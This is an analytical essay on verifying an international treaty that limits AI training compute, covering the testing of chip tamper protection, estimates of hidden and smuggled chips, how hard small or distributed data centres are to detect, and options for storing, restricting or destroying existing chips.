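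Stronger protection also uses space and power. Drawing on experience with smartcards and payment terminals, Ansari notes that a circuit needs extra components to avoid leaking its secrets while it works. He therefore thinks the 40,000 transistors Petrie allows for each security block may be too few. Larger blocks would still take up little of the chip, so designing and testing them would probably be the bigger expense.

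### What independent tests could settle

O'Gara and colleagues report that engineers have not extensively tested existing protections on high-performance AI chips. Much of the research concerns smartcards and small controllers, which use very little power, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and combines several pieces of silicon in one package. Testing may be difficult without the manufacturers' help, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest starting some of it on reprogrammable chips.

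The most useful test would be for outside laboratories to attack a batch of sealed chips and publish the cost, the time taken and the number of chips destroyed. The effort needed to break into the hundredth chip matters more than the effort needed for the first. If the hundredth still takes several days of expert work, tamper response could delay a state for a long time. If it takes only an hour, the enclosure would mainly deter smugglers and companies.

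A separate blind trial could measure how well inspectors recognise tampering. An attacking team would alter 30 chips and mix them with a larger number of untouched ones. If the inspectors identified all 30, they could be about 95 per cent confident of recognising at least nine in ten chips altered by the same methods. The 30 chips would cost about $1 million at the H100's release price. The trial would also show how often inspectors make false accusations, which could be very damaging between rival states.

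CNAS recommends a public prize for finding security weaknesses in today's AI chips. Petrie and Aarne cite the precedent of Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, which held a public contest to break the security of its RP2350 chip. Several entrants succeeded. Nvidia might dislike the publicity, but a regulator needs to know about such weaknesses before it relies on the chips.

A successful attack would show that the tested protection is inadequate against anyone with the same resources, but a failed one would be weaker evidence that it is adequate, because a state may have better methods and more time. Attacks on finished chips also reveal little about what the factory put inside them. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* calls the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using trusted execution environments for such monitoring. To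 make auditing easier, Nvidia would have to share its secret designs with a laboratory that both the US and Chinese governments accept, so that specialists could compare them with chips taken from ordinary shipments.

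## Whether chips outside declared facilities can be found

Laboratory tests and site inspections require a chip that somebody has already found, so they do not affect an owner who keeps 5,000 H100s in an undeclared warehouse. Monitoring a declared data centre does not reveal that warehouse, and neither does better security in next year's chips. A location check gets no reply from chips kept offline, and an expiring licence affects only chips that had the licensing firmware before they disappeared. Some critics would rather pay for more export officers than put controls in chips, but those officers would still have to find the warehouse.

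Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to keep control of known chips even if a treaty lowers its limit, because inspectors can check those chips one by one. They also expect inspectors to keep control of new chips, because very few factories make them. Hidden chips get much harder to find as the limit falls, so Koopmanschap and Barten think enforcement would fail first in the search for them. If every new chip were monitored, however, that search would have to succeed only once, when the treaty began.

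### A million chips with no known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI attributed 15.7 million of them to specific companies and another 1.12 million to China, leaving about 3.36 million with smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these. They estimate that around a million chips are truly unaccounted for, and use that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

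These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch AI's total as 20 million H100-equivalents, and Chip Briefing's *Weekly* gives its estimate for Chinese companies at the end of 2025 as 1.16 million H100-equivalents. Newer chips count as more than one H100-equivalent each, so there are fewer physical chips to look for.

The word "traced" also overstates what Epoch AI did. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the organisation estimated Nvidia's total sales and divided them among customers, using analysts' estimates, company statements and capital spending. For example, it put Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 21 per cent without following individual chips to Microsoft's buildings. The "Other" category is what remains after subtracting the known buyers, so errors in the other figures carry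 over into it.

One such error was as large as the whole estimate of unaccounted chips. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the group found in April that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from "Other", which inflated that category by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of the world total. The count also covers only five chip designers and starts in 2022 for Nvidia, so it leaves out some older chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's own range of hundreds of thousands to millions of chips with no known owner is safer to use than a single figure of 1 million.

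Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified facilities that house just 15 per cent of the total, partly because it looked only for large ones. Analysts at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat public figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because little is known about China's computing infrastructure. A government could also hide chips that belong to a well-known company. The figure of one million is therefore a reasonable guide to how many chips private buyers might be hiding, but a state could hide more.

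The total has grown quickly since that count, which appears to describe the end of 2025. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports, from Epoch AI's data, that capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year. If that rate holds, 20 million H100-equivalents would become about 50 million by the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A 5 per cent error in a total of 50 million would be 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

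Most AI computing power is not hard to find. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs records suggest that 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. A treaty that covered a few dozen companies could place most of the world's stock under monitoring, but finding the rest would involve thousands of buyers.

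### Smuggled chips as a test case

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips private sellers can hide from a government that is looking for them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of China's computing power. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's usual figure for Chinese companies left out smuggled chips, so many of these chips are probably counted among the 3.36 million with other or unknown owners.

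The researchers combined two estimates. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left the legal supply chain, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases, assuming that between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted chips are discovered. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, which mildly supports the total, although both estimates rely heavily on press reports and on guesses about what the press missed.

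Records can show that chips are missing without showing where they went. A Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China or be somewhere Nvidia did not look, and Epoch AI's range for the number smuggled starts at zero. Trade statistics have a similar gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference is good evidence that somebody concealed shipments, but inspectors can't use it to locate the servers.

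These chips are hidden from the US government, but not necessarily from the Chinese government. Selling them is legal inside China, and reporters found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces. If China joined a treaty and wanted to comply, its police could probably find many of the chips by questioning the sellers. The government could also buy chips from them if it wanted to cheat.

### From 100,000 chips to 100

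The table shows how a data centre's outward signs weaken as it gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that every 1,000 H100-equivalents use about 1 megawatt of power.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Sites that look or behave alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large, with a strong heat signature | Large data centres, cryptocurrency mines, heavy industry |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres, plus factories and hospital campuses |
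| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | About 1,300 to 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary packaged air conditioning | Millions of businesses in the United States alone |

According to figures from Epoch AI, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have matched the world's largest AI data centre in September 2024. Scher and colleagues compare the power use of hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city, and think it unlikely that any large data centre currently gets its power through buried transmission lines.

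A facility with 10,000 chips looks odd from above because it has a row of cooling towers beside a small building. The chips need only about 2,000 square metres, but their heat requires towers that are normally economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

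That clue disappears at 1,000 chips, because air-cooled chillers can provide enough cooling and many hotels have them too. For 100 chips, the cooling equipment is a type of air conditioning found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Analysts can also look for steady electricity demand, since most businesses use much less at night. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts.

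More efficient chips will weaken these signs further. If a new generation does the same work with half the electricity, a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s will draw only 5 megawatts and may no longer need cooling towers.

### Four missed data centres

The evidence that data centres become detectable at around 10 megawatts is thin. It comes mainly from Joshua Clymer's program for finding data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those, drawing 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

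A program that finds half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴), so the test can't rule out a moderately useful program. It also gives no results for sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, but their account of the cooling equipment is an independent reason to expect detection to decline sharply somewhere in this range.

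False alarms matter as much as misses. If a program wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a million ordinary buildings, inspectors would have 10,000 places to visit. They might manage that many visits inside one country over several years, but they could hardly do so in a rival's territory.

### Deliberate concealment

Clymer's program looked for data centres whose owners, as far as anyone knows, were not trying to hide them. A government that wants to hide one can choose a site where heavy power use is normal, or generate its own electricity so the utility has no record. Baker and colleagues add that a data centre would be hard to find if it were well hidden, for instance underwater, and kept strictly secret. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think sites at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal,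 but say they are very uncertain about the whole subject.

Combining detection methods helps less when owners are trying to hide their chips. If satellites and electricity records each miss half of all sites, the two together should miss only a quarter, provided that the misses are unrelated. But owners who hide from both methods will cause both to miss the same sites, so the combined share missed will be more than a quarter.

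The owner of a hidden site needs builders, technicians and spare parts, and each additional person who knows about the site might talk. Large sites need more of these people. A group of 100 chips needs hardly anyone, which is another reason small sites are harder to find.

### Whose cooperation each method needs

Some of these methods work without the suspected country's consent, and others depend on it completely.

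| Method | Cooperation needed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | Small sites look ordinary |
| Aircraft and drones | Permission to fly over | They see only the outside of a building |
| Sales and shipping records | Chipmakers, server makers and their governments | The trail can end at a dishonest reseller |
| Electricity records | The local utility | An owner can generate power on site |
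| Whistleblowers | People inside the project | Small projects have few insiders |
| Intelligence | None | Agencies may be unable to share their evidence |
| Challenge inspections | The host government | Inspectors need a suspicion to start from |

Sales records are the most useful of these for small clusters, because a sale leaves the same kind of record whether the chips go into one building or fifty. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the earlier MIRI catalogue of methods by Scher and Thiergart (2025), recommends tracking chips instead of data centres. Scher and colleagues add that even a secret state programme has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

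The records are also usually outside the suspect's control. The United States could obtain Nvidia's records without asking China, but not Huawei's, and Chinese inspectors would depend on American companies for most of the information they needed. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so the gap in American information is small compared with the world's stock of computing power, though perhaps not compared with a strict treaty limit.

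A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site that the host government has not declared. It can resolve a particular suspicion when satellite images or a tip have already identified the building. The host government will want to know why inspectors chose that building. Scher and colleagues think electricity data would help explain the choice, because governments can share it more readily than other intelligence. If the host refuses entry, the suspicion remains unresolved, so the treaty has to specify in advance what a refusal means.

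### Training across many small sites

An owner could also divide the chips among many sites, each too small to attract attention. The chips in a training run normally exchange results every few seconds, but in low-bandwidth training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a long time before exchanging changes with the others. The sites then average the changes and continue training from the result.

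An example shows how little the connection may limit such a run. The work of training is roughly six operations for each of the model's parameters (the numbers it learns) and each token (a piece of text) that it learns from. A model with 40 billion parameters and 4.2 trillion tokens would take

6 × 40 billion × 4.2 trillion ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is MIRI's ceiling. At two bytes per parameter, each exchange involves about 80 gigabytes. A connection of 1 gigabit per second needs about 11 minutes to send that much. If the sites had to exchange results every ten seconds, they would spend nearly all their time waiting. If they did so once an hour, they would lose at most about a fifth of it.

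MIRI's draft would leave sites with up to 16 H100s unmonitored. One hundred such sites could hold 1,600 chips, which on MIRI's assumptions could finish the run in about a week. If the slow connections and the infrequent exchanges wasted half the work, it would take two weeks, and if they wasted nine-tenths, about ten weeks. Halving the limit to eight H100s would only force the owner to find 200 sites.

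MIRI's limit on memory would be a modest obstacle. Common training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, enough for about 80 billion parameters. The model in the example fits easily, though much larger ones would not. The draft also forbids small clusters from working together on one job, but an inspector who found one cluster would see 16 chips that were legal on their own and would have to prove that they were working with others.

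The largest uncertainty is how much a model's learning suffers when a hundred sites exchange results so rarely. Koopmanschap and Barten list low-bandwidth training among the trends that will make a limit harder to maintain, but they do not estimate the loss. Even if the loss were small, a cluster limit would still have some value, because each extra site is another chance for the owner to be caught. If each site independently had a 2 per cent chance of discovery, the chance that all hundred stayed hidden would be 13 per cent (0.98¹⁰⁰). Baker and colleagues also expect whistleblowers and custody records to remain effective against small clusters. The weak point in their case is that one person could rent space at many of the sites without telling the landlords what the machines were for.

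### How many hidden chips matter

Pessimists can argue that the hidden stock already defeats any treaty. If 1 per cent of the million unaccounted-for H100s were in one building, those 10,000 chips would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, and no published method can reliably find a building of that size when its owner is hiding it. The owner could also run copies of an existing model instead of training a new one. Epoch AI calculates that one of Nvidia's GB300 chips can serve eight times as many AI agents as an H200. A test with a real model achieved only about half the calculated rate, which would still be a large gain per chip.

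Optimists point out that most chips without a known owner are probably spread among universities, small cloud companies and resellers with no plan to break a treaty, rather than gathered in a secret cluster. A violator would have to collect thousands of them, connect them and keep them running without anyone revealing it. The hidden site would still be much smaller than the largest declared sites, one of which had 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, so it would struggle to match what leading companies can do openly.

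Which argument is stronger depends on the treaty's ceiling. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest limit that Koopmanschap and Barten found, 10,000 hidden H100s would need more than three years to reach the ceiling, and 100,000 would need nearly four months. A search that reliably found sites with more than 10,000 chips would be good enough, at least until better algorithms made smaller runs dangerous. At MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to find sites with 1,000 chips, which could reach the ceiling in 12 days, and the evidence favours the pessimists. Missing such sites would matter less for export controls than for a treaty.

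### Counting from the factory's records

Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty most quickly by starting with chips that factories are known to have made. Chipmakers could supply a complete list of serial numbers, and inspectors could pick some at random and ask to see those chips. If they checked 3,000 and found every one, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the listed chips were missing, by the same arithmetic as for sampling altered chips.

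However, 0.1 per cent of a stock of 20 million is 20,000 chips, so a strict treaty would need many more checks. Owners would also have to produce the remains of scrapped chips, or inspectors would count honest losses as hidden chips. The United States could try this now with a sample of Nvidia's American customers, before asking other countries to take part.

Sampling would show how many chips are missing but not whether a search could find them. To test a search, a government could give analysts satellite images and electricity records for several thousand buildings, including 60 data centres of between 1 and 10 megawatts, without telling them which buildings were data centres. Repeating the test with owners paid to disguise their sites would provide the figures on concealment that Koopmanschap and Barten lack. Comparing a public training run across a hundred small sites with the same run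 in one building would measure how much computing a violator loses by spreading a run across sites.

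## What to do with existing chips until secure ones replace them

Once inspectors have found an AI chip, the parties to a treaty must decide what its owner may do with it. Today's chips can't give reliable reports when the owner controls the building and wants to cheat, and chips that could are years away. Until then, governments could destroy the existing chips, lock them up, restrict their use, or leave them running and accept the risk. The right choice depends on how long secure chips will take to arrive and how quickly a government that abandoned the treaty could start training again.

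### How long the wait could be

Published estimates of the wait for secure chips range from two to twelve years, partly because they measure different things. CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers only development and assumes that leading chip firms do the work. Ansari, citing the full CNAS study, adds four years for secure chips to spread widely enough. MIRI's researchers, on If Anyone Builds It, use the same study's figure of two to five years for protecting chips from a capable state that would face serious consequences if caught. *Can Hardware Save Us From Software* reads the study as giving four to eight years for fully tamper-proof chips, and puts the total wait at six to twelve years.

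| Estimate | Development (years) | Spread (years) | Total (years) | The clock starts when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as Ansari reports it | 1.5–4 | 4 | 5.5–8 | leading chip firms begin serious work |
| If Anyone Builds It, new chips | 2–5 | 4 | 6–9 | serious research begins |
| If Anyone Builds It, retrofits | 2–5 | 1–2 | 3–7 | serious research begins, with chips already tracked |
| Petrie and Aarne, new chips | 1–4 | 2.7–3.9 | 3.7–7.9 | a manufacturer begins serious work |
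| Petrie and Aarne, retrofits or firmware | – | – | 2–4 | a well-funded outside project begins, if its devices fit existing servers easily |

The estimates also end at different points. Petrie and Aarne stop counting when the old generation is no longer useful for developing leading models, but the old chips will still exist. A chip that is too slow for the largest models of 2032 can still help with a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. So for a treaty with a fixed limit, the time needed to retrofit existing chips is a better guide than the time new chips need to overtake them.

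MIRI's estimate of one to two years for fitting the devices seems reasonable in terms of labour. The world's stock at the end of 2025 was roughly 20 million chips in H100-equivalents, which would fill 2.5 million eight-chip servers. If a team of technicians can retrofit four servers in a working day, 2,000 teams would need about 310 working days. Factories would also have to make the devices, and inspectors from both sides would have to check them, which could easily take longer.

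Little of this work has begun. Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready for large-scale use by 2027, because they expected data centres built between 2025 and 2030 to be used for AI development long afterwards. Work on their design has since stalled, although *Can Hardware Save Us From Software* names two start-ups that are working on physical protection for servers or chips. If serious research began in January 2027, the retrofits would be finished between early 2030 and early 2034, based on MIRI's figures.

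The quickest useful step is probably a tamper-evident enclosure for existing servers. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that data centres could have it within one to three years. It would show tampering, but not what the chips were computing.

### Why a halt in production keeps old chips important

Old chips become less important only if factories keep making new ones. The table shows what share of the world's computing power would still come from insecure chips once all new chips were secure. It assumes that total computing power has been growing 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI's data suggest, and that no old chips wear out.

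| Production of secure chips | Insecure share after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time to fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing at the present rate | 38% | 6% | 1% | 2.4 years |
| Stays at its first-year level | 38% | 17% | 11% | 5.6 years |
| A quarter of that level | 71% | 45% | 33% | 22.5 years |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | never |

A treaty that stopped chip production would leave the world with insecure chips until somebody retrofitted or removed them. But letting production continue would give countries more chips to cheat with. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in which two rival countries stop advancing AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. If the country that is behind cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. If it cheated after two years, it would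 need only 5.7 months, which would give the leader less time to discover the violation and respond.

As that time shrinks, deterring a violation requires more monitoring. In Gan's main example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries after 18.9 months, sooner than even the fastest estimate for retrofits. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months. Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, and they depend on assumptions about what each country gains. The claim that the need for monitoring will grow is much more convincing, since under any treaty that limits training but not the number of chips, a cheater will have more chips to use each year.

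Governments could avoid both problems by letting factories supply a secure chip only in exchange for an old one of equal computing power, which would keep the world's total constant. If the total had been growing 2.6-fold a year, a year's production would equal 1.6 times the existing stock, so factories could in principle replace all of it in about seven and a half months. It would be difficult to persuade owners to pay for chips that add no capacity. Aarne and Petrie propose the more modest step of taking a census of existing chips and then recalling some of them for retrofitting.

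Aarne and Petrie can accept a partial recall because they worry less than MIRI about old chips. They expect whoever has the most computing power to stay ahead and to use its better models to defend against the weaker ones that others train. This is plausible while the leaders keep advancing, but during a pause somebody with enough old chips could overtake them.

### How quickly a party that quits could resume

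Suppose a government with 100,000 H100s leaves a treaty and starts a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about a fifth of the size of the largest runs by late 2025. At 40 per cent of a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so the run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. They would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. The table uses the same 100,000 chips to compare what governments could do with the existing stock.

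| Option | What inspectors can confirm | Access they need | Computing lost | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP after quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location reports alone | Roughly where the chips are | None | None | 29 days |
| Left in place with added monitors | Declared work, within a margin of error | Installation and regular visits | Little, apart from banned work | 29 days |
| Gathered, with permitted work only | Which chips are there and how owners use them | Continuous | Large training runs | 29 days |
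| Slow links between servers | That no fast connections exist | Regular visits | Large training runs | About 6 weeks |
| Gathered and switched off under seal | That the chips are there and idle | Cameras and regular visits | All of it | About 5 weeks |
| Destroyed | That the chips no longer exist | Once, to watch | All of it, permanently | 12 weeks to more than 10 years |

The figures for sealed chips and slow links include one week to restart the servers and two weeks to fit fast cables. Both times are guesses, and a government that had prepared in secret could be faster.

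The first three options give a defector the same head start in computing, but they differ in how soon other countries find out. At a watched site, a government has to expel the inspectors or disable the monitors before it can train openly, so other countries know on the first day. With location reports alone, the chips can keep reporting the correct address throughout the training run, and other countries might not learn of it until the new model appears.

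How long it takes to replace destroyed chips depends on who controls the factories. If the world's stock grew from 20 million H100-equivalents to 52 million in a year, factories would be adding about 88,000 a day. A government that could obtain 1 per cent of that output, and put each chip to work as it arrived, would finish the training run in about 12 weeks. Destroying chips therefore does little to delay a country with good access to the factories if they keep running. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding could take a decade or more if governments decommissioned the chip supply chain as well.

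### Switched off under seal

It is much easier for inspectors to confirm that a chip is switched off than to confirm what a running chip is doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the simplest way to shut chips down, which is for the operator to unplug a whole data centre from its main and backup power supplies. Inspectors can check this without trusting the chips or seeing any code, using the site's electricity use, what they know about its own generators, and perhaps thermal images.

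When a large site switches off its AI chips, its power use falls from about 100 megawatts to almost nothing, which is clear evidence that they are off. A small group of chips left running is harder to notice. A thousand H100s draw about 1 megawatt and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. If the building also holds ordinary servers, their power use might hide that megawatt. Switching off everything would solve this problem but would also interrupt computing services for any bank or hospital that relied on the ordinary servers.

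The operator could unplug only the AI chips and let inspectors confirm this with cameras or visits. Keeping AI chips in separate buildings would make the check easier. The draft from *If Anyone Builds It* asks governments to do this, but according to its notes, separating AI chips from other hardware could be more inconvenient than monitoring a mixed site.

A chip that is switched off produces no heat, so its enclosure needs no cooling, which is one of the hardest problems in designing a secure enclosure. Inspectors could lock whole switched-off servers in steel containers, seal the doors and point cameras at the containers. No technician would need to open a container for routine repairs, so any opening would be suspicious. This needs no new chip technology and could begin long before the retrofits are ready.

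The chips would sit idle for perhaps three to seven years. The owner of 100,000 H100s would have $3.4 billion of unused equipment, at the chip's release price. If chip production continued elsewhere, much of that equipment would be out of date by the time it could be used again. Governments would probably have to compensate owners, and people who use existing AI models would have fewer chips to run them on.

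Sealing only the surplus would cost less. If a site needs 60,000 of its 100,000 chips to run existing models, inspectors can seal the other 40,000. This also makes it easier to account for the site's computing, because the remaining chips are busy with declared work and have fewer spare hours for anything else.

### Permitted work under watch

Gathering chips in monitored facilities and using them there for permitted work would preserve most of their current value. *If Anyone Builds It* would allow work unrelated to AI, or approved AI work such as running old models. Inspectors would need continuous access and would have to rely on existing, imperfect methods to distinguish running a model from training one.

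This option is safe only if the models that the chips may run are safe. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty mainly to prevent training. They warn that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when run, or that could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control the running of models too. That would require much more intrusive checks. The case for keeping the chips in use is therefore stronger if governments sign a treaty soon than if they sign one after several more generations of models.

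### Slow links between servers

Inspectors could also leave the chips running but remove the fast connections that large training runs need. A trained model can often run with little communication between servers. For example, a model with 40 billion parameters fits in the memory of one H100 server. That server might produce 10,000 tokens of text a second, which at about four bytes per token is only 0.3 megabits per second of outgoing data.

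If the same server were training the model together with others, exchanging 80 gigabytes every ten seconds would require 64 gigabits per second, about 200,000 times as much as serving customers. A cable limited to 1 gigabit per second would therefore nearly halt ordinary training without affecting customers. With no link, a server of eight H100s would need ten years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But models too large for one server need faster links between a few servers, so the treaty would have to allow small connected groups.

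Inspectors would check network cards, cables and switches, and return to look for hidden connections. They would not need to examine customers' data or the models. For companies worried about their secrets, this is a considerable advantage over recording network traffic or repeating samples of the work.

The weakness of this approach is that a 1-gigabit cable would slow low-bandwidth training only a little. MIRI names progress in this kind of training as one of the main difficulties for external checks. It suggests that chips designed only to run models would be a better long-term answer. Some companies already sell chips specialised for this, but MIRI thinks a determined state might still train models on them. Replacing existing chips with these would also take time.

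Link limits would delay a defector for longer if inspectors removed the fast network cards and switches and stored them in another country. The owner would keep the chips and could still serve customers, but would have to find tens of thousands of replacement parts before starting a large training run. A government could stockpile these parts in advance, so inspectors would need to monitor sales of network equipment as well as chips. The measure might still delay a defector by months at a small fraction of the cost of locking up the chips, and the parties could reverse it by returning the parts.

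### Chips left where they are

Many owners would prefer to keep their chips where they are and add monitors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that even under pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes involves building special-purpose verification devices and installing them in data centres, so it would not be ready when a treaty was signed.

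Retrofits are especially needed in countries barred from buying Nvidia's newest chips. Petrie and Aarne point out that such a country can't get secure chips by waiting for the next generation. It will keep using older or domestic chips, and those are the ones its rivals will want to monitor. If only a few secure chips are available at first, Aarne and Petrie suggest using them to test finished models in a way other countries can verify. This takes far fewer chips than monitoring a whole training run, but it gives no information about models the owner keeps hidden.

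Location reports alone require the least from owners. CNAS suggests that firmware could also add an early form of operating licence to chips exported to countries where smuggling is common. That may be enough for export control until better hardware arrives, but under a treaty, location reports would not stop any chip from being used for training or give warning when a training run began.

### Destruction

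Destroying the chips gives the most lasting protection if governments also close the factories. Inspectors would count the chips and watch a machine shred them. They wouldn't have to check seals for years afterwards, and no later government could expel them and seize the chips. MIRI's researchers believe that one successful violation could cause human extinction, and anyone who shares that belief has good reason to want a delay of ten years instead of five weeks.

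Scher and colleagues take this argument seriously but still choose to keep the chips. They want people to be able to go on using today's models, and they think governments are more likely to accept a treaty that allows it. They are optimistic that good verification, backed by the political will to enforce it, would stop a rogue state even if it had chips. But they admit that their draft may not strike the best balance. The technical evidence on delay supports destroying the chips, so their decision to keep them rests mainly on a political judgement.

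That judgement is probably right, because governments rarely sign treaties that they can't leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that they mainly specify how a member may withdraw, and that none sets out conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke expects governments to want a plausible way out of an AI treaty especially, because their view of the risks and benefits may change quickly.

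Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from the treaty, based on a scenario in which a non-member country has acquired enough chips for a leading training run and begins to build a data centre for them. The fastest such data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest one planned at the scale of a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) is due to take 12. Members would have time to respond if their own chips were in storage, but if they had destroyed their chips and closed the factories, they could spend years rebuilding while the non-member trained its model.

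Hidden chips create a similar danger inside the treaty. If both sides destroyed all the chips they had declared but one had concealed 10,000 H100s, that side could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days, and the honest side could not match it. If the honest side had instead kept a million H100s in sealed storage, it could do the same run in three days once the chips were working again. No inspectorate can yet rule out a hidden site of 10,000 chips, so governments would take a real risk by destroying their own.

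However, being able to restart quickly could make a crisis worse. If each side can resume within weeks, either might do so on a false alarm to avoid being second. Destroying the chips removes that temptation, but long-term storage reduces it only if restarting is slow. This is a good reason to store chips away from their servers, or to keep an essential part in another country. If reinstalling 100,000 chips took four months at a steady pace, and each joined the training run as soon as it was ready, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 12 weeks. The defector who destroyed its chips would need the same time if it had access to 1 per cent of the world's new ones.

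Iran's 2015 nuclear deal used both storage and destruction. It required Iran to put its surplus centrifuges from Natanz into storage under continuous monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Iran also had to remove the core vessel of its reactor at Arak and fill the vessel's openings with concrete so that nobody could use it in a reactor again. After the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, Iran could return stored centrifuges to service, but not the vessel.

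The negotiators were able to combine the two because the equipment posed different risks and had different uses. A treaty on AI chips could do the same. Governments could destroy chips that engineers can't retrofit and that do little useful work, and seal or supervise the rest until the new devices are ready. The two sides could destroy chips in equal batches, with inspectors confirming each batch before either side started the next. If inspectors found that one side had an undeclared cluster, the other could stop while it still had most of its chips.
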